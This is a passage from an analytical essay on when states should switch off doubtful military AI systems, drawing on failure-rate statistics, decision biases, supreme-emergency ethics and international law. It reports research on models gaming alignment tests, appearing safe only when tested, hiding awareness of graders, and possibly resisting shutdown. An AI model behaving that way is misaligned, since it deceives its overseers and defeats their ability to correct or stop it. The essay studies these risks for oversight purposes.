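because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty clean days rule out only rates above about 10% a day, and a clean year only rates above about 0.8%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean days, or eight years. If the system fails once in that time, the requirement grows to about 13 years. Few wars last that long, yet in the invented example a daily chance of 1 in 1,000 was enough to make H nine times B.

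Engineers can collect trials faster than one a day. A simulator can run 3,000 raids in an afternoon, but the bound then holds only for raids like the simulated ones. A state with 100 batteries collects 3,000 battery-days in a month, but that figure counts as 3,000 trials only if the batteries fail independently. Identical copies of one program share their faults, and they may all meet the same new decoy on the same night. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent batteries that m correlated ones are worth:

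m / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is only 0.1, then 100 batteries are worth about nine, and the month of clean running rules out only rates above about 1.1% a day.

Correlated failure also makes H larger. If each of the 100 batteries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, an average of 0.1 fail per day whether or not the failures are independent. Independent failures would nearly always happen one at a time, and neighbouring batteries could cover the gap. If a fault strikes every copy at once, all 100 fail together about once in 1,000 days, and no neighbour can cover the gap. Anthropic's research suggests that AI agents are prone to correlated failure, since 冷眸 reports that agents built on the same underlying model varied little and tended to make the same key decisions.

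The formula assumes that q stays constant, but attackers change their methods, so the nights that matter most are the least like those on record. Software updates cause a similar problem because a record covers only the version that was running. The Pentagon has ordered its forces to deploy new AI models within 30 days of release. If a supplier replaced its model every month, no version would have more than a month of clean running, and the upper bound for each would stay near 10% a day. Part of the old record may still apply if the change is small, but someone has to show that it is. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* states that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

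Even tests for misalignment may mislead. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled a test. In some cases the models' ordinary performance held steady or improved as they used a shortcut more often.

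Experiments that look for the cause of a failure are far more efficient than waiting for one. Højmark and colleagues needed only about 300 attempts in each condition to find the 78-point difference in promise-breaking, because they changed what the model believed about its grader. A defence ministry could require a similar experiment before it fields a model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the experiment gives a positive result for 70% of misaligned systems and 10% of sound ones. A positive result would raise a 2% suspicion of misalignment to 12.5%, enough to justify switching the system off even under the example's wartime threshold of about 10%. A negative result would lower it to about 0.7%, which is still well above the peacetime threshold of 0.11%, so it would not justify switching the system back on in peacetime.

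### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In July 2026 OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported security incidents involving AI. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, guesses that the model in a recent OpenAI incident was a version of GPT-6 still in training. Incidents like these have dates and witnesses, so the risk is less diffuse than people assume when they argue for keeping doubtful systems running. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents without a count of the times similar models behaved properly, which they don't have.

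Evidence about military systems mostly concerns ordinary error, which does not require a system to pursue a goal of its own. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list 26 systems from public data, 14 of them already in use. They warn of brittleness, a rapid decline in performance outside training conditions, and of commanders who trust the output too much. One example is a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

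Evidence linking misalignment to military AI is missing. The alignment experiments did not test weapons, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues' warnings about weapons concern reliability far more than hidden goals. A commander also doesn't know what share of comparable systems are misaligned or how often a misaligned one would do harm in combat, and both numbers are needed to apply the break-even rule.

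Documenting misalignment in a fielded weapon would require unusually good records. After a false engagement, investigators would have to determine whether the system mistook an airliner for a missile, or recognised the airliner and fired anyway. They could replay the engagement with small changes to the track and see what altered the decision. A language model's written reasoning might also help, but it can be incomplete. Højmark and colleagues cite monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Armed forces also tend to keep such records secret. Most inquiries that blame an ordinary mistake are probably right, but few would have the evidence to rule out a misaligned goal.

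## Why do visible losses outweigh uncertain ones?

Nobody can measure the chance that a particular weapon is misaligned, so commanders have to judge it largely from what they have seen, and they see missed intercepts far more often than accidents. Part of their reluctance to switch a system off is rational. War raises B, the daily benefit of a sound system, and in the invented example that alone raises the break-even probability from 0.11% to 10%. The rule then supports keeping the system on at a 2% suspicion of misalignment but not at 20%, unless B or H has changed again. Psychologists and political scientists have found several habits of learning that could explain why a commander would keep a system on above the break-even probability.

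### Learning from experience

People tend to give a rare event more weight than its probability warrants when they read the odds, and less when they learn the odds by experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared these two ways of learning the odds with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. They gave each student three of six choices between pairs of options, taken from an earlier experiment. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before choosing one for real money.

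One choice resembles the commander's. The students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, but only 28% of those who sampled did. Across the six choices, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average.

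The students who sampled stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across two buttons, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the choice above, all 12 students who saw fewer big losses than expected took the gamble, as did 6 of the 13 who saw at least the expected number. Recent outcomes also influenced choices more. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

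The stakes were tiny, since a point was worth two cents and the worse option cost a student less than half a cent on average. Fox and Hadar (2006) attributed the result to sampling error, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, look for an effect beyond it. On Fox and Hadar's account, the students judged sensibly from what they saw, but had seen too little. A commander would also have seen too little, since an unsound system in the invented example has a 97% chance of getting through a month without an accident. If sampling error were the whole problem, telling commanders the odds would solve it. But people who know the odds can also shift toward the risky option. Offered a sure loss of 1 or a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they tend to prefer the sure loss at first, then switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results.

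A ministry deciding whether to buy a new system usually learns its risks from a written assessment, while a crew that has run a system for a year has learned them from experience. If these findings carry over, the ministry will tend to overrate a small chance of disaster and the crew will tend to underrate it. Doubts that would stop a state from buying a new system may therefore not be enough to make it switch off one already in use.

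### Near misses

Crews get some warning of rare accidents, because a faulty system will sometimes almost cause one. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near-miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure, and argue that managers learn little from such events because they count them as successes. Their later work with Matthew Cronin, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for safety professionals, reports that the reassuring interpretation is much more common.

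Suppose a battery orders a launch at an airliner but has no interceptors left, and that an unsound system produces such a near miss in 30% of months and a sound one in 10%. The near miss is three times as likely if the system is unsound, so a commander who put the chance of unsoundness at 2% should raise it to 5.8%. A second near miss the next month should raise it to 15.5%, which is above the wartime threshold. A commander who recorded both months as accident-free would put it at about 1.9%.

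It matters what stopped the accident. If an operator noticed the airliner and cancelled the launch, the event is evidence against the software, but also evidence that the operator's check works, and a working check lowers H. If the missile didn't launch only because the launcher was empty, the event is not evidence that the check works.

### How one-sided feedback moves the threshold

A commander who shuts a system down sees the missiles that get through but never the accident that the shutdown may have prevented. One who keeps it running sees the interceptions and, on nearly every day, no accident. This feedback is one-sided, since the record shows the harm from wrongly shutting a system down but almost never the harm from wrongly keeping it running.

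If a misaligned system would intercept as well as a sound one until it caused the accident, the break-even probability of misalignment is 20/180, or about 11%. The threshold commanders actually use could drift upwards as follows.

1. An anomaly raises the suspicion to 15%. The commander rightly switches the system off for ten days of tests, and 200 more people die in raids. The shutdown avoids about 270 expected deaths, but all of them would have come from one accident that had only a 0.15% chance of happening in those ten days.
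2. Reviewers count 200 deaths and find nothing to set against them. They tell commanders to wait for a suspicion of 25%.
3. A later anomaly raises the suspicion to 20%, and the system stays on. Over ten days this saves 200 lives and adds about 360 expected deaths, so it is the wrong choice. But the chance of an accident in that time is 0.2%, and 499 times out of 500 the reviewers see only the lives saved.
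4. They conclude that 25% was, if anything, too cautious, and raise the threshold again.

More generally, let v be the share of the accident's expected harm that reviewers see. If they minimise the losses they can see, they will recommend switching off when p exceeds 20/(180v), which is the correct threshold divided by v. If they see half the harm, their threshold will be 22%. If they see a ninth or less, they will never recommend switching off.

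The reviewers in this example judge each decision by its result. A ministry that judged decisions by the losses expected at the time would not drift this way, but it would need an estimate of p, which is hard to get. Real records are less one-sided than these invented ones because they include near misses and false engagements. How far those move the threshold back depends on whether anyone counts them as failures.

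### Voters and blame

Elected leaders have a further reason to care most about the losses people can see. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in some 3,100 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person increased the president's party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

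Voters may undervalue prevention because they cannot see how bad a flood would have been without the levee. Healy and Malhotra mention this explanation but do not test it directly, and one of their results suggests a different one. Voters rewarded only relief that went straight to individuals, and not collective relief such as clearing debris, even though anyone could see it. The study is therefore strong evidence that voters undervalue prevention, but weaker evidence that invisibility is the reason. Missile defence is also a collective good, so voters may give leaders less credit for interceptions than leaders hope.

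Voters probably blame leaders for what they see them do. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish incumbents for severe weather damage but respond far more strongly to how officials act. If a missile hit an apartment block just after a leader had ordered a defence system off, the leader would have to answer for both the damage and the decision.

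Commanders have similar incentives, and short postings strengthen them. During a six-month posting, an unsound system in the example has about a 16% chance of causing the accident. A commander who thinks there is a 20% chance the system is unsound therefore has only about a 3% chance of being in charge when the accident happens. If the commander switches the system off, the extra deaths begin with the next raid.

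### Who has to prove what

Organisations can also favour keeping a system by requiring proof from those who want to stop it. On 27 January 1986, the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised the agency to wait. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. The worst leakage of hot gas had occurred on the coldest earlier launch, at about 12°C, and forecasters expected the night to be below freezing. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

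Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that they had been required to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. In an ordinary review, the contractor had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly. The engineers' evidence was too thin to prove the launch either safe or unsafe, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose the argument. Gas had also leaked on a launch at about 24°C, and the engineers could not say how much worse a colder joint would perform. Managers had also come to accept the damage from earlier leaks because those shuttles had returned safely.

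Delaying Challenger would have taken time and money, whereas standing down an air defence system can lead to deaths within hours. Under the break-even rule, doubters therefore need stronger evidence in war, but only up to a point. In the original example, a commander who starts with a 2% suspicion that the system is unsound should switch it off on evidence that is about 5.4 times as likely if the system is unsound as if it is sound. If "proof" means being 95% sure that the system is unsound, the evidence has to be about 930 times as likely. Officials who ask whether anyone has proved the system unsafe are using the second standard, but the urgency of the war justifies only the first. They can also build the second standard into paperwork, for example by having staff log each refusal as a "risk of inaction" without logging the risk of each approval.

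### What the public will accept

Public unease about autonomous weapons might push leaders to stop using them, but it seems to weaken when people hear that the weapons are necessary. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this on a convenience sample of Americans in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Most respondents who got no extra context opposed the weapons. Others read that the weapons would protect American troops or, in some versions, work better than the alternatives, and support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

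Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons, criticised the design of Horowitz's experiment in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She objected that the experiment primed people with military benefits, and argued in her exchange with Horowitz that it left out humanitarian effects such as civilian deaths. Horowitz replied that he had wanted to see whether existing opposition would survive favourable information, and that unfavourable information would probably increase it. Both points seem right. Carpenter's objection also applies to Emil Michael's missile question, which assumed a working system. Soldiers and veterans, whom the weapons are supposed to protect, may be harder to persuade, since Good Authority reports that they were more opposed than civilians in Carpenter's survey.

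Public support for AI weapons also rises when rivals have them. In an early Brookings survey, 30% of adult internet users thought AI should be developed for warfare, and 45% thought the United States should do so if adversaries already were. In a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 Americans, 39% supported developing autonomous AI weapons, and 53% did if other countries developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that American defence officials present the competition with China in much the same way.

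The questions in polls like these already suggest that a rival exists. *AI on the Battlefield?* used an experiment with 2,500 Americans and found that news of rivals developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for them. News of allies doing so also increased support, which fear of an enemy cannot easily explain. People may partly take other countries' choices as a sign that the weapons are normal or useful. The news about rivals did not reduce support for international limits.

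Information about the risk of error seems to affect public support for autonomous weapons more than the kind of enemy does. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support in all four countries, but whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports on 999 Americans who chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a UN-backed operation. Most were averse to the autonomous drone at first, but support moved sharply towards it when its risk of misidentifying a target was even slightly lower. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found from two American surveys that moral conviction is widespread, but that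 some people's views depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Respondents in every country gave the least support to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Yet people who saw AI as riskier for society were somewhat more willing to support military AI, including that system. They may think that something so dangerous is too powerful to leave to rivals, or may simply regard AI as important, and a single survey is not enough to establish which explanation is right. The survey did not cover Ukraine or Israel, and none of the experiments described here tested people living under missile attack. Most also concerned developing or using a weapon rather than leaving a doubtful one switched on.

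### When visible accidents make institutions too cautious

The same habits can make institutions too careful when the visible losses are accidents, as critics of slow drug approval have argued for decades. A harmful drug has identifiable victims, and the regulator who approved it may face a public inquiry, while patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have saved them. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, Congress tightened American drug law in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new rules had more than halved the flow of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. In the 1980s AIDS activists made deaths from delay visible, and the Food and Drug Administration began to approve drugs for serious illnesses on earlier evidence.

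The same excess caution could arise in air defence. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites psychological evidence that people tolerate errors by humans much more readily than errors by machines, so one airliner shot down by software might turn opinion against a system that saves more lives than its crew could. The caution could also last, because a commander who keeps the system off never finds out how many missiles it would have stopped. If the fallback works tolerably well, the mistake may go unnoticed. Crews' fear of their own weapons malfunctioning may add to the caution.

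Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 may be an example of overspending on prevention, because passengers can see it and remember why it exists. But fear can fade quickly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2% named flood protection as their main concern. A state under nightly attack is unlikely to forget about missiles, but it may go years without a serious accident. This one-sided feedback is more likely to make the state too willing to keep a doubtful system than too quick to switch it off, at least until the system causes a highly visible accident.

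## Does a supreme emergency justify using unproven systems?

A defender who has estimated the risks fairly may still face a rule against running an unproven weapon. Premise 6 of the argument for keeping a doubtful system on is that the survival of the state overrides such a rule. The idea comes from the doctrine of supreme emergency. The political philosopher Michael Walzer developed that doctrine in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) to address the deliberate killing of civilians, a much graver act than running an unproven weapon.

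### Two conditions and a burden of guilt

The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from Winston Churchill. In December 1939, as the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to stop shipments of Swedish iron ore to Germany. He told the cabinet that the letter of the law must not stand in the way in such an emergency. Walzer kept the phrase but thought Churchill had misused it by overriding the rules "at the first minute rather than the last". The British army had not yet fought a battle, and the government hoped for a quick victory more than it feared defeat. It also greatly overestimated how much losing the ore would hurt Germany. The navy laid the mines in April 1940, German troops landed in Norway the next day, and the ore kept flowing for the rest of the war.

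For Walzer, a supreme emergency is a danger that is both imminent and of an exceptional and horrifying kind. The threat of losing territory, paying an indemnity or accepting a new government is not horrifying enough. He thinks the threat of a Nazi victory over Europe was, and he concludes, "not without hesitation and worry", that a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would be too. Even in a supreme emergency, he allows leaders to attack innocent people only if they have no other way to fight and win.

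He contrasts this with a sliding scale, on which a state may break more rules the more just its cause is. He rejects the scale because it gradually erodes rights, and because soldiers who merely believe their cause is just can use it too. In a supreme emergency, the victims keep all their rights, so leaders who override those rights are guilty of a crime, even though they were right to commit it. In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", he explains why a community's survival could matter so much. He describes a political community as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, and says that only the destruction of humanity would be a greater loss (quoted in Primoratz, 2011, *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*).

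John Rawls adopted the supreme emergency exemption in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), partly because of what Nazism threatened and partly because of the value of constitutional democracy. He thought Britain could claim the exemption while fighting alone after the fall of France, and perhaps somewhat longer, but not when it bombed Dresden in 1945. Under his version, Nazi Germany could never have claimed it, however close to defeat.

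### An inaccurate weapon

Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities from late 1940 to the summer of 1942, which also relied on an unreliable weapon. British bombers could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that about two thirds of the aircraft sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those, about 22% of the force, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. A city was therefore about the smallest target crews could expect to hit. In June 1940 their orders had forbidden indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, crews were ordered to aim at city centres, and by early 1942 at built-up areas instead of dockyards or factories.

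Nobody knew whether the raids would work. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, forecast in 1942 that bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by the following year, and other scientists disputed his figures. Walzer calls the decision a wager of a certain crime against an immeasurable evil. He would allow a leader to make that wager after studying the case closely, taking the best advice and looking for alternatives. In July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Soviet resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The raids went on until 1945, and most of the roughly 300,000 Germans they killed died after the emergency had passed.

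Walzer's permission for the early raids looks too generous. He admits he has no clear notion of how much they changed the probability of a German defeat, yet the excuse depends on their changing it a good deal. Doubt about whether a weapon works is also doubt about whether breaking a rule to use it will avert the disaster. A government that pleads supreme emergency for a doubtful system has the same difficulty, because the less it knows about the system, the weaker its claim that survival depends on it.

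### Can the exception stay narrow?

Brian Orend, who wrote a book on Walzer's theory, objects that the doctrine abandons rights for utilitarianism, the view that only consequences count, as soon as the stakes rise. Walzer invites the charge by calling his position "the utilitarianism of extremity". But a utilitarian would add up deaths in every war, while Walzer forbids acting on that count when doing so would only bring a faster or more complete victory. Primoratz points out that a theory can give weight to consequences without holding that nothing else matters. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, also defends the doctrine as "tightly cabined" and consistent with the plural values in the rest of Walzer's work.

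Orend would treat the leaders' act as wrong but excusable, like that of a terrified man who grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz replies that governments make such decisions in committees with time to compare the options, and that colleagues would exclude anyone thinking like a frightened animal. His reply applies equally to doubtful air defences, since commanders usually decide about them between raids. Daniel Statman argues instead, in "Supreme Emergencies Revisited" (2006), that a threatened group has a special permission and so does no wrong. This avoids the paradox of a crime that is right to commit, but it also removes a useful check, because a leader who expects to answer for the victims has a reason to keep looking for alternatives.

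C. A. J. Coady asks why only states should have the exception. Some insurgents also speak for a people, and if they qualify, it is hard to say why a large corporation or a cornered individual does not. Each extension makes the exception less rare, so Coady would abolish it. Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, adds that the early British raids were terrorism by Walzer's definition, although Walzer condemns terrorism categorically. Walzer later conceded that a non-state group might resort to terrorism to prevent genocide, but thought no recent campaign had faced such a threat.

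Primoratz offers a better revision. He objects that Walzer's descriptions of the danger range from a threat to morality itself down to a threat to a state's independence, and he counts only two cases as supreme emergencies: the extermination of a people and its expulsion from its land. His test protects peoples instead of states, and outsiders can apply it. Walzer's central example, the bombing of German cities, fails the test, but Primoratz accepts this and calls the bombing an atrocity.

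Another problem with a looser test is that both sides can pass it. Nathanson observed that many Americans thought their civilisation was at risk after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably thought the same about theirs. Rawls's limits on who may claim the exemption help little in practice, because most governments consider themselves decent. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether enemies could use the idea too. He reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes destroy the circumstances that make restraint workable, not as proposing a change to the laws of war. On that reading, neither an enemy nor one's own defence ministry can cite the doctrine as a rule.

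Leaders may also misjudge the danger, as Churchill did over Norway. Primoratz replies that people can misapply any moral rule. That is true, but few rules do so much harm when misapplied. People far from the danger do not always judge more calmly, either. In a British poll in 1941, about three quarters of people in northern rural areas that bombing had barely touched wanted reprisal raids on Germany, compared with 45% in central London.

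### Risking lives and taking them

No published work seems to apply supreme emergency directly to military AI, so the extension made here is new and untested by critics. In the closest study, *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) ask when an army may expose civilians to autonomous weapons that sometimes malfunction.

Bomber Command killed civilians on purpose, whereas a crew that leaves a doubtful interceptor battery on is aiming at missiles and accepting some chance of hitting an airliner. Just war theory already tolerates unintended harm to civilians if it is proportionate and soldiers take care to reduce it. In the invented wartime example, a 2% suspicion meant 3.6 expected deaths a day from keeping the system on and 19.6 from switching it off. With those figures, a defender who had taken reasonable precautions could plausibly justify keeping it on without appealing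 to national survival.

A rule may still forbid using the system, such as a ban on fielding it before its tests are complete. If breaking that rule is a lesser wrong, could a lesser emergency justify it? The military ethicist Stephen Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, argues that supreme emergency is just an important case of familiar rules about when people may violate rights. If he is right, a smaller wrong should require less danger to justify it. This standard depends on the size of the wrong, whereas the sliding scale that Walzer rejects depends on the justice of the cause.

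It also means that a modest emergency excuses only a modest breach. An official doesn't need to invoke the nation's survival to shorten a review by a week, but one who invokes it to field a system that might kill thousands should be able to show that the nation might not survive without that system.

Imposing a risk is not always a lesser wrong, either. If an army runs 500 unsound systems and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident on any day, it should expect an accident every two days on average. The army would not intend those deaths, but it would know in advance that people would die, though not who.

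### Who bears the risk

Simpson and Müller require an autonomous weapon to put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and to keep that risk as low as the technology allows. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers have no complaint if they are less likely to drown with it than without it.

A low total of deaths does not satisfy them. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why.

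| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for each of 20 million people | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for each of 20 million | 20 |
| Shift the risk | 1 in 19 million for each of 19 million; 1 in 100,000 for each of the other 1 million | 11 |

Shifting the risk saves the most lives, but it benefits everyone else by making a million people five times as likely to die, and those million people can reasonably object.

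The neighbours in the invented example, who gain nothing from the interceptions, are in the position of that million. At a 2% suspicion, keeping the system on saves about 19.2 expected lives a day among the defender's own citizens and loses about 3.2 among the neighbours. The total favours keeping it on, but the defender fails a test applied to each group separately.

Other groups have weaker complaints. The defender's troops accept danger as part of their work and usually benefit from the defence, though they can hardly consent to a fault they haven't been told about. Citizens also benefit, and in a democracy they can vote out the government that took the risk. An interceptor poses little danger to enemy civilians, but the same software could put them in considerable danger if it also chooses targets on the ground. Simpson and Müller reject the view that an army may increase the risk to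 enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers.

A defender's duties to third countries resemble Britain's duties to Norway. Walzer accepts that a neutral country may be blind or selfish, but denies that this entitles the side with the just cause to use that country's people as resources. Only a supreme emergency could override their rights. Premise 6 therefore matters most, and the conditions are strictest, when a system endangers outsiders who have not agreed to it. A defender can sometimes avoid the problem by asking the neighbouring country for consent, which it may give if it fears the same attacker.

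Simpson and Müller's test compares two risks as though both were known. With a doubtful system, the defender has only an estimate and cannot assure people outside its borders that they are safer with the system on. Under this test, missing evidence therefore weakens the defender's case for running the system, even where the break-even rule would justify keeping it on.

Someone also remains responsible when software kills. Simpson and Müller compare commanders who deploy a nearly autonomous robot with those who arm children, and hold both responsible for the unjust deaths that follow. Walzer considered a computer that would answer a nuclear attack automatically, and thought that its designers and the leaders who ordered it would be responsible for the counterattack because they had planned it. A leader who knew of doubts about a system and kept it on has not planned an accidental launch at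 an airliner, but has chosen to risk one, and on Walzer's account an emergency would not remove the guilt.

### Is the doubtful system the only way?

Most air defence systems have a fallback, which is a serious obstacle to the plea of necessity. In the example, a sound system saves 7,300 more lives a year than the fallback. Losing those lives would be terrible, and preventing that is a strong reason to keep the system, but the loss would not decide whether a people survives. Even in a supreme emergency, a particular weapon may not be necessary for survival. The plea should therefore rest on how much turning the system off would raise the risk of disaster.

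Emil Michael's missile question comes closer, because the fallback against a nuclear or hypersonic missile may be poor. But he was negotiating terms of use for a shield that did not yet exist, and no attack was under way. A government has to agree on such terms in advance because it could not negotiate them in 90 seconds. That also leaves time to test the system, so the urgency of the imagined attack cannot excuse skipping tests.

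A state can also create its own necessity. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, defended the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as the way to avoid a far bloodier invasion. Walzer replies that the Americans' own demand for unconditional surrender, which they could have relaxed, made the invasion necessary. In the same way, an army that has scrapped its manual equipment and let its crews forget how to use it may have no alternative to a doubtful system. The danger to lives is just as real, but the officials who got rid of the alternative share the blame for whatever the system does.

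### An emergency that lasts for years

Walzer's doctrine suits a moment of crisis, but many wars last for years, and a measure can outlast its justification, as the British raids did. The atomic bomb is another example. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build it were refugees who feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress. That ended their emergency, but by then they had largely finished their work and could not control how the bomb was used.

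Walzer thought nuclear deterrence immoral because it threatens to kill millions of people, but he saw no practical alternative while rivals could make the same threat. He concluded that supreme emergency had become "a permanent condition". He still thought that states in that position must look for a way out, and even run some risks to find it.

An army can stop relying on a doubtful system by settling the doubt or rebuilding the fallback. An army that skips a test in the first week of an invasion may have had no choice. By the third year it has had a thousand days to run the test, and it can no longer blame the invasion for the missing evidence. The risk also accumulates, and over three years an unsound system in the example has a 67% chance of causing the accident.

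### When the system could be the disaster

Suppose that the feared fault is misalignment, and that the system has enough access to a state's weapons to destroy the community it protects. Extermination is then possible whether the state keeps the system or switches it off. Let e be the amount by which the system lowers the probability that the enemy destroys the community, and s the probability that the system destroys it. If the two disasters are equally bad and other losses are small beside them, the state should keep the system only if

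e > s.

The size of the disaster cancels out. Suppose the system lowers the chance of destruction by the enemy from 5% to 4% but has a 2% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned system would destroy the community half the time. Then e and s are both 1%, and the horror of defeat gives no reason to prefer either course. If the system's failure would also destroy other peoples, it is the worse disaster, and the state should switch the system off. Some wartime physicists faced a similar choice when they feared an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

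The demand for an imminent danger does not necessarily settle the choice in favour of keeping the system, even though missiles arrive on a known night and the danger from a misaligned system has no known date. Imminence matters in Walzer's theory mainly because it shows that no better chance to act will come. A misaligned system with wide access might stop its operators from switching it off, so their last chance could pass without anyone noticing. Switching it off also needs less justification, because the government may breach its duty to protect its citizens but would not be killing anyone.

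This argument matters for systems that connect many weapons and for proposals to give AI a part in nuclear command. It does not support criticism of a simple point-defence gun, which could not destroy a country.

### What the law allows

The law comes closest to supreme emergency in an International Court of Justice opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law ever permits their threat or use. According to the Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the threat or use of such weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be unlawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president's casting vote carried it.

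The paragraph leaves the question open and does not grant permission, though governments sometimes read it that way. Advisory opinions also do not bind states. Elsewhere the International Court of Justice held clearly that force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and must also obey humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and others in war. A weapon that is already unlawful does not become lawful because a state uses it to defend itself. But the law restricts weapons by prohibiting them, so a weapon needs no specific permission, and an AI system is not unlawful merely because it is new. Many states must still review new weapons before using them.

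Some states argued that nuclear weapons could never be a proportionate response, because an exchange would probably escalate. In its opinion, the International Court of Justice declined to quantify that danger, but told states to bear the "profound risks" in mind when they judge proportionality. By analogy, a government that relies on self-defence should consider the danger from its own weapon even if nobody can measure it.

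A state that breaks an obligation can sometimes plead necessity. Article 25 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows the plea only if the act was the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. The plea fails if the state helped cause the situation. It would therefore usually fail if the state had a working alternative to the unproven system, and might fail if the state had scrapped one years earlier.

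A state can hardly ever plead necessity for breaking the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook that humanitarian law already applies to emergencies, so necessity is no excuse unless a particular rule allows it. Military necessity is a separate idea that applies within those rules. A government could not use Article 25 to excuse an indiscriminate attack by software that it had reason to distrust.

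The defender might plead necessity against a third country, for instance if its interceptors crossed a neighbour's airspace without permission. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the defence as covering obligations owed to "a less imperilled State", which fits a neutral neighbour well. But if an interceptor brought down the neighbour's airliner, the defender would have to argue that it had not seriously impaired one of the neighbour's essential interests, and few courts would accept that. Article 25 does not govern the weapons tests that a country's own law requires, and a government can often waive those tests without pleading necessity.

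## Which checks can be waived when a threat is urgent?

To skip its own tests, a defence ministry seldom has to claim that the nation's survival is at stake. In the United States, the secretary of defense need only find that soldiers are likely to die without a particular weapon, and an official can then waive the laws on testing it. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has gone further, telling its staff to weigh AI's risks as though a war had already begun.

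### Buying weapons in a hurry

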